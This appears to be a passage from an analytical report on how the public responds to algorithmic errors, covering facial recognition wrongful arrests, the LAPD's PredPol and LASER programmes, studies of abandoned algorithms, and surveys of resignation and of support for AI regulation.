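The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists 15 known wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches in the United States by June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine by March. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, and police had put at least seven in photo lineups because of a match, according to INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups.

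Detroit has about 0.2% of the country's population but accounts for three of the 15 known cases. Its police may have been unusually careless. Another likely reason is that Detroit had a log of searches, an oversight board, and active local journalists and lawyers looking for such cases, while errors elsewhere went unrecognised. The true number is therefore at least 15 and could be much higher.

Some errors probably end in convictions. Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, said that people arrested after a match and a lineup often face strong pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record (Insurance Journal, 2024). An innocent person may reasonably accept a plea bargain because they expect the court to believe the lineup. They are then recorded as guilty, and nobody counts the match as false.

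In most known cases of wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match, police had been warned that results could be unreliable, according to the ACLU of Maryland. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes police in Florida treating possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police arrested Robert Dillon over a crime in Jacksonville Beach, a city he had never visited. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time. He is suing, as is a Tennessee grandmother who spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota and wants $10 million (ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026)).

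In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied only on a facial recognition match. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In Woodruff's case, Levy had noted that the detective would probably have been immune anyway, because no court had previously warned police against relying on the technology in this way. Kentucky and Michigan are in the same federal appeals circuit, so the new ruling may help later claimants in both states overcome such immunity.

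BridgeDetroit counts at least 15 states that now restrict or regulate police use of facial recognition. New Jersey, for instance, requires police to tell defendants when they have used it. This disclosure could help wrongly accused people more than a warning to detectives would, because it gives the defence a reason to question the lineup.

### Support for the technology despite its errors

In a 2022 Pew Research Center report, 46% of Americans surveyed thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and 27% were unsure. About two thirds expected police to use it to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often than others. Some supporters must therefore have expected unequal treatment and still approved of the technology, which is closer to tolerance than to fatalism.

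British support is higher. In a survey for the Mayor of London's policing office in early 2025, 85% of respondents backed the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition to find serious criminals and other wanted or vulnerable people. Live systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a much smaller database than the one police searched in the Williams case. That October the force reported ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people, from about 3.1 million faces scanned in a year.

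Someone who approves knowing that there were ten errors in 3.1 million, which sounds negligible, is making the kind of judgement Chloe made about fraud flags. But the survey took place before the force published the figures, and the question described whom police were looking for without mentioning mistakes. The 85% are therefore evidence that Londoners value the purpose, weaker evidence that they accept the error rate, and no evidence about whether they think errors are preventable.

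People who support police use of facial recognition often also want limits on it. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 49% of people supported its use in day-to-day policing with appropriate safeguards, while 55% wanted the government to restrict police use. Some people must have held both views. They had evidently not concluded that errors were unavoidable, though they might have doubted that the government would act.

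Views of police facial recognition differ widely by race. In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 39% of the public were concerned about police use of the technology, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. In the United States, Pew found in 2019 that 61% of white adults but only 43% of Black adults trusted the police to use it responsibly. The people most likely to be wrongly matched were the least willing to accept the technology, so general approval partly reflects the views of people who face little risk from it.

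Experience of the police probably explains part of this gap. Ben Bradford and colleagues analysed a survey of Londoners in 2020 and found that people who trusted the police and saw their authority as legitimate were more likely to accept live facial recognition. A more accurate algorithm might therefore do little to reassure someone whom officers have repeatedly stopped without good reason.

### Distrust and silence

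People who distrust the police have the most reason to complain about a false match, but distrust can also keep them from complaining. A complaint about an arrest usually goes first to the police department that made it, and complainants have to give their name and address. Sociologists use the term legal cynicism for the belief that the law and its officials are illegitimate, unresponsive and unable to protect people. It resembles low efficacy, but it concerns the institution rather than the algorithm.

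Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk (2016) looked for this kind of withdrawal in Milwaukee after a newspaper revealed that police officers had beaten a Black man, Frank Jude. They estimated that residents made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls over the following year than they otherwise would have, with more than half of the loss in Black neighbourhoods. Michael Zoorob disputed the finding in 2020, arguing that it depended on an outlier in the data, and the original researchers defended it. Even if the estimate is right, it covers calls for help rather than complaints, and someone too wary to call the police might still talk to a lawyer.

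Using American survey data, Sarah Brayne (2014) found that people who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or jailed were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools, all of which keep formal records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or volunteer groups, which usually don't keep such records. This looks more like caution about being traced than general apathy, although they may also differ from other people in ways the data did not capture.

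A wrongful arrest can have the same effect on someone with no such history. One woman on the ACLU's list, also called Williams, was arrested over crimes in Maryland after a bank investigator's search returned her name. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and was released in December, far from home, without a phone or money. Five years later, according to the ACLU of Georgia, she is still trying to recover and worries that she might draw police attention again without knowing why. Such fear gives people a reason to avoid the authorities, including those who handle complaints.

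## Predictive policing in Los Angeles and why authorities abandon algorithms

In the 2010s the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) ran two programmes that used crime data to choose which streets to patrol and which people to watch. It had dropped both by April 2020, after years of protest. Unlike the three people wrongly arrested in Detroit, most of the people affected had no error to point to, and they couldn't appeal against more frequent patrols. The activists who fought the programmes mostly objected because they saw them as the latest way of over-policing the same neighbourhoods, not because the software had made mistakes.

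### Forecasting where crime will happen

PredPol, short for predictive policing, is software that its makers adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, explains how the department used it. The software analysed ten years of crime records, using only the type, place and time of each crime. Twice a day it marked boxes on a map, about 500 feet on each side, where it predicted crime was most likely in the next 12 hours. Officers drove to the boxes when they had no calls to answer. The department began with one area in 2011 and later offered PredPol to all of them, for predicting thefts of and from vehicles.

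The software did better than the department's own analysts in a trial covering three areas of the city. Crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the places it chose, and patrols sent there cut expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from patrols sent to the analysts' choices. A second study found no significant change in the proportion of arrestees who belonged to minorities. But the analysts also worked from past crime records, so the trial could not show whether errors in those records had distorted both sets of choices.

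### How patrols shape the records

Police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer found. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) gives the example of a department that makes drug arrests around public housing and ignores drug use on college campuses. Software trained on its records would forecast drug crime around public housing. If officers then patrol there more, they find more crime, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast.

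Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 100 crimes a month, of which residents report 30. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol finds four more crimes wherever it works. In the first month six patrols happen to be in East and four in West, so the police record 54 crimes in East and 46 in West. The effect on later months depends on how the department uses these figures.

| Crimes recorded (East–West) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
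|---|---|---|---|
| All patrols go where records are highest | 54–46 | 70–30 | 70–30 |
| Patrols follow the records in proportion | 54–46 | 52–48 | 51–49 |
| In proportion, but residents report nothing | 24–16 | 24–16 | 24–16 |

In the first row, East appears to have more than twice as much crime as West, and later months don't correct this. In the second row, the gap closes because residents of both areas file the same number of reports, which make up 60% of the records. Patrols supply the other 40%, so each month's gap is 40% of the previous month's. In the third row, which resembles drug possession, patrols supply all the records and the original gap never changes.

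PredPol chose the highest-risk boxes, which is closer to the first row. But the LAPD used it for vehicle crime, which victims often report, so the feedback loop was probably weaker than it would have been for drugs. If people in a heavily policed district avoid calling the police, the records there will understate crime, which also weakens the loop.

The feedback loop has not been shown to have operated in Los Angeles. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed millions of forecasts for 38 law enforcement agencies, which its journalists had found through a link on the LAPD's website. The forecasts fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods. But only one agency supplied more than a few days of data on when officers had been in the forecast areas, so the journalists could not establish the effect on stops and arrests.

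The inspector general's figures suggest the effect may have been small. In January 2019, Los Angeles police made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and 74% lasted less than a minute. Officers who only drive past are unlikely to discover much crime.

### Scoring people

The other programme, Operation LASER, targeted people as well as places. It began in one police area in 2011 and had reached 16 of the city's 21 areas by 2018. Analysts mapped crime hotspots, kept them for at least nine months, and drew up lists of "chronic offenders". The programme's designers compared this to removing tumours with laser surgery.

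Analysts read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning people, and picked out individuals for a closer check. They gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the previous two years added one point. From 2017 analysts gave five points for every recent violent arrest or gun incident. The 12 people with the highest totals in each area went on its list. Officers could then receive a bulletin with the person's photograph, address and vehicles, and could write to the person or knock on their door.

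A man on probation whom police records describe as a gang member would have 10 points. If officers recorded 20 contacts with him in two years, he would have 30 points without any violent arrest. About 59% of the people in the department's database had 25 points or fewer. Staff told the inspector general that a contact counted only if it arose from an incident involving a gun, but no document defined "contact".

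The feedback is more direct here than in PredPol, because the list gave officers names to look for and a new contact could add a point. Dennis Kato, a deputy chief, told The Intercept (2018) that people came off the list if officers did not stop them. Nobody told them when they came off. Kato admitted that the system was not ideal.

### The campaign and the audit

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group based in Skid Row, a poor district of downtown Los Angeles, formed in 2011 to oppose police files on "suspicious" behaviour such as photographing buildings. Its founder, Hamid Khan, had been an organiser in the city for decades. In the interview *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte, 2023), Khan said that members spent six to eight months talking to homeless people, day labourers and undocumented immigrants before the group went public. The group later used public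 records requests to find out how the forecasting programmes worked, and sued the city in February 2018 for more documents.

The coalition published its findings that May, along with a survey of 300 residents. Of these, 76% said police never stopped them and 2%, or six people, said police stopped them at least 11 times a week. Six people are too few for a precise figure, but the group discussions also showed the contrast between neighbourhoods. One resident said asking how often they saw police was like asking how often they saw a bird. Another thought officers knew people's names and friends before stopping them. Residents evidently sensed that police were collecting information about them, even when they didn't know about the points or the boxes.

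MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reports that the civilian Police Commission ordered an audit in August 2018 after the coalition asked for one. The inspector general, Mark Smith, found 637 people in the chronic offender database. He interviewed staff in eight areas, two of which did not use the points at all and five of which accepted informal suggestions from officers. Among the people with detailed scores, 44% had one violent arrest or none, and about half had no arrest involving a gun.

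Smith could not tell whether either programme had reduced crime. Violent crime fell by 5% inside the LASER zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4% outside them. Up to a third of the police time recorded in the zones came from cars parked at police stations and other police buildings that analysts had included by mistake. For PredPol, one computer system recorded that officers in the Devonshire area spent 3,877 hours in the boxes during 2018, and another recorded 901.

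The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition gives a harsher account than Smith of who was on the list. In *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, it writes that a fifth of those listed had no previous arrests or police contact. Smith did find that 112 people (18%) had zero points, but thought this was probably because some areas had never calculated their scores. The coalition also writes that nearly half of the people targeted were Black, whereas Smith counted 31% of those on the active list, in a city where fewer than one in ten residents is Black. Smith noted that this share was close to the Black share of arrests for violent crime (34%). That comparison does not show whether the list was fair, because uneven policing would affect arrests too.

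Smith also looked for complaints from the 637 people. Only one complaint clearly arose from being on the list, and seven others, from four people, might have. Fatalism could explain some of this silence, but more of it is probably because people didn't know they were listed. Four of the eight areas did not send letters to the people they listed. About 7% of the 2,250 updates in the database, or roughly 160, recorded a letter, so at most a quarter of those listed are known to have received one.

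People who did know had reason to doubt that complaining would help. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition says in its *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020) that the LAPD had upheld none of the thousands of complaints of biased policing filed since 2010.

### The department's reasons for stopping

The department stopped using the chronic offender lists in August 2018, as the audit began, but the public did not find out until March 2019. In April, protesters disrupted a meeting at which commissioners questioned whether the programmes worked. Chief Michel Moore argued that the programmes had helped bring crime to its lowest level in years. The next day, Moore and other leaders ended the rest of LASER. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), the department's spokesman said the data was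 inconsistent. Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith said the programmes had eroded public trust, and thanked residents for raising concerns over a long period.

PredPol lasted another year. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Moore announced changes to it in October 2019. That month, the coalition got 450 academics to sign a letter rejecting the thinking behind PredPol. Moore ended its use on 15 April 2020 in a memo citing the city's financial crisis and the pandemic. Khan told BuzzFeed News that the community's organising was the real reason.

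Smith had reported a year earlier that the department got PredPol free. *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (The Next Web, 2020) reports that Moore cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so presumably the free arrangement was ending. The pandemic explains the timing well, but the department still had to decide what to cut, and a forecasting tool with no proven effect and many opponents was an easy choice. The protest and the audit therefore probably contributed, though Moore had reason not to say so.

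### An old problem with new tools

Khan calls police surveillance "a continuation of history" and says that computers make old practices look neutral. People who believe this will not expect better data to fix the problem, and that doubt is one half of fatalism about error. The coalition nevertheless spent years going to meetings, requesting records and suing. It concluded that the department should abolish the programmes because nobody could repair them.

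This does not show that such a belief makes people organise. Khan was an experienced organiser long before PredPol existed, and the belief may be common among people who never joined anything. The reported survey questions also did not cover whether residents thought they could change police practice. The coalition gave residents a group to act with, which Douglas and Wildavsky's fatalists lack, and this may have mattered more than their beliefs about algorithms.

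Rejecting reform also had a disadvantage. Smith had recommended that anyone on a list be told so and be able to appeal, and the department was planning such a process before it ended LASER. The coalition regards such reforms, including audits, as a way of making surveillance respectable. An appeal would have helped someone like Gabe, but it would also have made the list easier to defend.

The coalition was right to expect replacements. In April 2020, the month it stopped using PredPol, the department announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. In a letter that July, the coalition argued that the new program kept the old methods under new names, with "micro geographic locations" in place of hotspots, and demanded that the department end it. Bhuiyan reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 Guardian article, *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*. PredPol renamed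 itself Geolitica and kept selling to other police forces. Santa Cruz, California, went further than Los Angeles and banned predictive policing in June 2020.

In 2026 the argument in Los Angeles is about cameras that read licence plates, a type of data that LASER's analysts also used. In July the Police Commission suspended the use of one company's cameras until there was more oversight and public input (*LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks*, 2026). The coalition was still attending commission meetings in August (Quyen, 2026, *Weekly Update 8/24*). In October the City Council voted 9–6 to veto a trial with another company, one vote short of the ten needed, so the trial went ahead (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). Elsewhere in California, police in the San Francisco Bay Area are buying new data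 analysis software that critics fear will increase racial profiling (Firstenberg, 2026, *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software*). The campaign has not prevented new tools, but most of the council voted against one of them.

### How other algorithms came to an end

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) compared 40 cases, including Los Angeles, to find out how organisations come to abandon harmful algorithms. They started with cases they knew from research, searched the web, read every report posted before 2024 in three databases of harm caused by algorithms, and asked activists and academics for more. Because most of the cases were American or European, they also searched specifically for cases from elsewhere. A case qualified if an organisation had abandoned the algorithm or critics had called for it to do so.

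They chose 40 qualifying cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation to build a timeline, and stopped when new cases added no new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms, and 16 of the campaigns took place outside the United States.

The researchers describe six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing:

- Discovery: the public learns that the system exists or does harm.
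- Diagnosis: critics gather evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting records.
- Dissemination: they spread it through the press, social media or protest.
- Dialogue: the owner responds, often with a denial at first.
- Decision: the owner or a higher authority keeps, repairs or abandons the system.
- Death: the owner stops using it, and those harmed may seek redress.

Pittsburgh began a predictive policing trial in February 2017 without telling the public, who learned of it in October 2018 from a research paper. Students requested records and later gathered 3,600 signatures. In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, the city said the trial had ended, and in September the council banned predictive policing.

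Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, though usually under pressure. Oregon's child welfare agency dropped a screening tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about such tools, and an American charity shut down its eating disorders chatbot two days after a user's screenshots of harmful advice spread online. Court cases took years, and lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement over cuts to disabled people's care. The researchers also found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them.

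The study does not count how often organised opposition, the press, audits or courts came first. Its case descriptions mention a court ruling or legal settlement against at least six of the 40 systems, but a court cannot come first because somebody has to sue, as happened with Robodebt, which two lawsuits brought down, and with Detroit's facial recognition rules. In Los Angeles, organised opposition came before the audit, and the audit came before the end of LASER. In Oregon, the press seems to have been decisive. Public demonstrations were rare in the study, so the exam protests in England were unusual.

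Public records also limit what the study can show about motives. Few owners explained their decisions, and the researchers suspect that some had financial reasons they did not disclose. By contrast, the LAPD gave a financial reason for ending its use of PredPol, and critics suspected a political one. The study dates the end of PredPol's use to 2019, but Moore's memo is from April 2020.

### Systems that nobody opposed

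Organisations abandoned 60% of the algorithms in the study, but that figure is not the success rate of opposing an algorithm. The researchers chose cases for their variety and documentation, and successful campaigns probably left more documents than failed ones. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it. PredPol qualifies because cities such as Los Angeles stopped using it, although The Markup found its forecasts for 38 agencies.

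The figure is even weaker evidence about harmful algorithms in general, because the study was unlikely to include a system that nobody opposed. If there were 100 harmful systems in the world and only the 40 in the study had met opposition, 24% would have been abandoned. If there were 1,000, it would be 2.4%. The study's data would be the same in either case. Johnson and colleagues do not claim that the figure applies to harmful algorithms in general, and they describe their cases as a starting point, not a complete list.

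If people put up with a harmful system because they think resistance is useless, there will be no petition, lawsuit or news story for a researcher to find. The study is therefore least likely to include the cases where fatalism is strongest. The same is true of systems whose victims never learn about them. Quiet withdrawals can also be missed, as the end of the chronic offender lists nearly was.

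To measure how often harm goes unopposed, researchers would have to start with a list of systems instead of a list of disputes, check each system for errors, and then see who objected. The voluntary Dutch register of government algorithms could supply part of the list. A study that started from complaints would have missed LASER almost entirely, since only one of the 637 people in the program's database had clearly complained about being there.

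## Surveys of resignation, from personal data to AI

Surveys of randomly chosen people are the most direct way to look for fatalism among those who stay silent. Someone who was on a police list and never complained leaves little for a researcher to find, but a pollster can still telephone that person. Since 2015 researchers have used these surveys to measure resignation, which means wanting control without expecting to have it. They began with personal data, and pollsters now ask similar questions about AI, though rarely about its mistakes.

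### Wanting control and expecting none

Americans have long told pollsters that they care about privacy while handing over their data for small rewards. Marketers explained this "privacy paradox" as a trade that informed customers were happy to make. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper tested that explanation with a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users in early 2015. Of the respondents, 91% disagreed that a discount made it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge, and only 4% accepted all three trades that interviewers described.

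Turow and colleagues thought resignation was a better explanation. Interviewers read out a series of statements, including "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online" and another that began "I've come to accept that I have little control". Of all respondents, 84% agreed with the first and 65% with the second. The researchers classed the 58% who agreed with both as resigned. Of all respondents, 41% were resigned and also believed that what companies knew about them could hurt them.

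This is a loose test of resignation. "Come to accept" could express defeat, or just an awareness that marketers collect a lot of data. The statements also concerned only the respondent's own control, so a person could agree with both and still expect Congress or a court to restrain the marketers. The 58% is therefore better evidence that people doubt their own power than that they believe nothing can change. It is also only slightly above the 55% (84% of 65%) who would have held both opinions if the two were unrelated.

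Interviewers then asked whether respondents would let their usual supermarket record all their purchases in return for discounts, and 43% said yes. Of these, 57% were resigned, while 32% believed in such trades even on a generous definition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release, *Americans Resigned to Giving Up Personal Data, Study Finds*, attributed most people's disclosures to a belief that marketers would take the data anyway. But 58% of all respondents were resigned, which implies that resigned people were no more likely to accept the discount than others (about 42% compared with 44%). Turow and colleagues also found no correlation between resignation and accepting such offers.

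The survey still undermines the marketers' argument, because many people who took the discount did not think such offers were fair. Marketers had inferred approval from behaviour, as Australian officials did when benefit recipients did not answer a letter. The survey also suggests that resignation does not always make people passive, since more than half of the resigned respondents did not take the discount. They doubted they could control what marketers knew in general, but they could still turn down a particular offer.

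Respondents also answered 13 true-or-false questions about marketing practices and the law. Half got six or fewer right. Those who scored higher were more likely to be resigned, so ignorance is a poor explanation for resignation. People who know how little the law restricts marketers may understand better how little control they have. If the same is true of algorithms, telling claimants how often a model makes mistakes could leave them more resigned, unless they also learn how to get a mistake corrected. But Turow and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they could not show that learning the facts makes anyone resigned.

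White and more educated respondents were more often resigned than others, whereas the people whom welfare and police systems wrongly flag are disproportionately poor or from ethnic minorities. Resignation about marketing is evidently not confined to people who have been harmed by a government office, and the 58% is a poor guide to how many benefit claimants are resigned.

### Whether companies encourage resignation

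Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that resignation is a rational response to surveillance by companies, and that routine corporate practices encourage it. These practices include jargon and misleading names, such as "privacy policy". In the 2015 survey, 58% of respondents wrongly thought that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information without permission. A customer who relied on the name and later learned otherwise might reasonably decide that reading such documents is a waste of time.

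Public offices can also make people feel resigned, whether or not they intend to, and Robodebt's unreliable website may have done so. A company gains when customers stop trying to protect their data, and a ministry may save money when claimants stop appealing, but these gains don't show that the company or ministry caused the resignation. To test Draper and Turow's theory, researchers would need to give similar customers either clear or confusing privacy controls and then measure how much control they felt they had.

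If resignation is rational, trying to restore people's confidence without changing the practices they are resigned to would mislead them. For example, a claimant who learns to believe in appeals will be worse off if the office still ignores appeals.

Other researchers have described attitudes close to resignation. Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick held focus groups with young American adults for a 2016 paper on what they called online apathy. Participants understood the risks to their privacy but felt violations were bound to happen. In the same year, Christian Hoffmann, Christoph Lutz and Giulia Ranzini proposed the term "privacy cynicism" for a mixture of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust that makes protecting one's data seem pointless.

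These terms overlap, but the differences affect how much people press for safety. Apathetic people don't mind losing control and have no reason to demand a law. Cynics expect companies to behave badly, and may want strict laws for that reason. Resigned people mind a great deal, and might support a law but do nothing to bring it about. A researcher who recorded only whether people had changed their privacy settings could not tell the three groups apart. The first statement in the 2015 survey helps by screening out anyone who doesn't want control.

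People may be more resigned to a welfare office's use of their data than to a shop's, because they have less choice. A customer who dislikes a supermarket's loyalty card can pay full price or shop elsewhere, but a benefit claimant must hand over whatever data the ministry requires or go without the money. However, some claimants may think it fair that the state checks their data before paying them, which would be tolerance rather than resignation.

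### Whether resigned people wanted privacy laws

Turow and colleagues did not ask respondents directly whether they wanted stricter privacy laws. They cite another 2015 poll, by the consultancy Bain & Company, in which two thirds of more than 900 consumers thought it should be illegal for companies to collect or use such data without prior consent. Bain did not identify which respondents were resigned.

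In the 2015 survey, 56% of American respondents wrongly believed that the law required a pharmacy to get their permission before selling information about the over-the-counter drugs they bought. People who think they already have a protection have little reason to campaign for it.

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of Americans said they had little or no control over what companies did with their data, 61% doubted that anything they did would make much difference, and 72% wanted more regulation of companies' use of personal data. The last two figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% of Americans wanted more regulation even though they doubted their own efforts would make much difference. The true share was probably higher.

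Resignation about data has not faded either. In a later study from the Annenberg School for Communication, *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, nearly everyone wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, but most thought such control was practically impossible.

### Control over AI and confidence in government

Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reported in 2025 that 57% of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control. At least 18% must have given both answers and would count as resigned in roughly the 2015 sense. However, control over whether AI is used is different from control over its mistakes. Someone may accept that a bank will use AI whatever customers think and still expect it to correct an error.

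In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

The change between 2024 and 2026 was much larger within each party. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Many people seem to have been judging the officials in power, and an election can reverse that kind of pessimism. If they had lost confidence because they thought nobody could control the technology, a change of president should have made little difference.

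### Demand for rules in the polls of 2026

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. In February and March, 65% said too little and 8% too much. In June and July, 68% said too little and 8% too much. The rise is within the margin of error, even though 1,241 people took part in both surveys, which makes changes easier to detect.

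Fear of AI did not appear to weaken demand for government action. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. The most worried respondents still wanted a government response, although in Witte's model great fear can lead people to avoid a subject. The survey did not measure whether they expected a response or had done anything to get one.

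Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked in October whether people wanted more or less regulation of AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. When respondents chose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, the most common choices were independent experts (48%) and a new federal agency (33%). The 17% who trusted nobody on the list were rejecting even bodies that do not exist yet, so their answer is closer to fatalism than a lack of confidence in the present government would be.

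Other polls paired support for limits with distrust of those who might impose them. In September, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought so, and that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The strongest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, which found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

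| Poll | Concern or demand | Distrust | Share who must hold both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly | 67% have little or no confidence in government to regulate it | at least 30% |
| Labow, September | about 80% want human control to be a high priority | 39% trust neither party to handle AI well | at least 19% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 86% back independent safety standards | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | at least 60% |

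The last column uses the same formula as before to give the smallest overlap the percentages allow. Most Americans must therefore both distrust the leaders of AI companies and support safety standards for them. This is consistent with people wanting outside rules because they don't trust companies to regulate themselves. Distrust of government is harder to reconcile with support for regulation, since the government would have to write or enforce most of the rules.

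The wording of these questions probably makes demand look stronger than it is, since hardly anyone will tell an interviewer that human control of AI is unimportant. Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, slower development, but respondents would not necessarily feel it themselves. The pollsters also asked about AI in general, and a person thinking of chatbots or lost jobs can support more regulation without having any view on how a welfare office selects claims for investigation.

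Navigator also asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from only 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. This rapid growth shows that familiarity had not made people stop caring about AI. But 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, so AI was still far from deciding most people's votes.

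Opinion moved faster on data centres, which people could see near home. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Residents can identify a proposed building, find others affected and attend a planning meeting, whereas people wrongly flagged for fraud usually learn of it from a private letter, if at all. Testing whether people who express support in a survey will also sign a petition requires experiments that give them the chance.

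### Trust and support for regulation in seven countries

If people who distrust the government give up on regulation, they should support it less than people with more trust do. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their confidence in their government and, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation".

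Support for regulation was strong in all seven countries. After allowing for country, age, income and other characteristics, Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in government nor political ideology predicted who supported it. People were more likely to support regulation if they saw AI as a risk or knew more about it. Knowledge was also linked to resignation in the 2015 survey. The same people could expect little control over their own data and want rules for everyone, but the two surveys used different tests of knowledge and took place ten years apart.

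This is evidence against the idea that distrust reduces support for regulation, but it is limited. The statement measures what people think is needed, but not what they expect or would do. A person can agree that AI requires regulation and be certain that no government will ever regulate it properly. Distrust could also lead some people to give up and others to demand stricter rules, and these effects could cancel out. The trust question was about government in general, so respondents may have had different views about its ability to regulate AI.

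The researchers also ran an experiment on which AI rules people prefer. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals, which varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. That gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, respondents chose safety roughly 60% of the time. The preference was about as strong for AI in policing as for AI in the workplace and in warfare.

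Respondents on average preferred that governments rather than companies write the rules, but the difference was only about a quarter as large as the one between safety and innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. Even the less popular kinds of proposal received average ratings above the midpoint, so people who disliked one form of regulation had not generally concluded that regulation was useless.

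People with lower incomes and less education supported regulation less. As in the German survey on credit scoring, this could reflect lower expectations. The researchers defined the elite as people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs. But respondents outside the elite put safety ahead of innovation more strongly than the elite did, so they evidently did not care less about harm. They may have less experience of regulation helping them, or may not connect the word "regulation" with the protection they want.

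### How people explain harm from AI

Percentages reveal little about how people reason about harm. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, studied this between 2022 and 2024 with 8,255 people, using methods that included interviews, discussion groups and survey experiments. It had concluded from earlier work on algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care that people underestimate the need for society to manage AI (FrameWorks Institute, 2021).

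*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) describes several common ways of thinking about AI. One is to assume that technology is objective and helpful. People who think this way treat harm as an exception and blame whoever misused the system, so they see more need to punish bad actors than to regulate an industry. They are not fatalists, because they think harm is avoidable. But a ministry could use their explanation to blame a careless employee and keep the model. Participants in the experiments by Lima and colleagues blamed designers as well as users, so people may look beyond the user when a story mentions who built the system.

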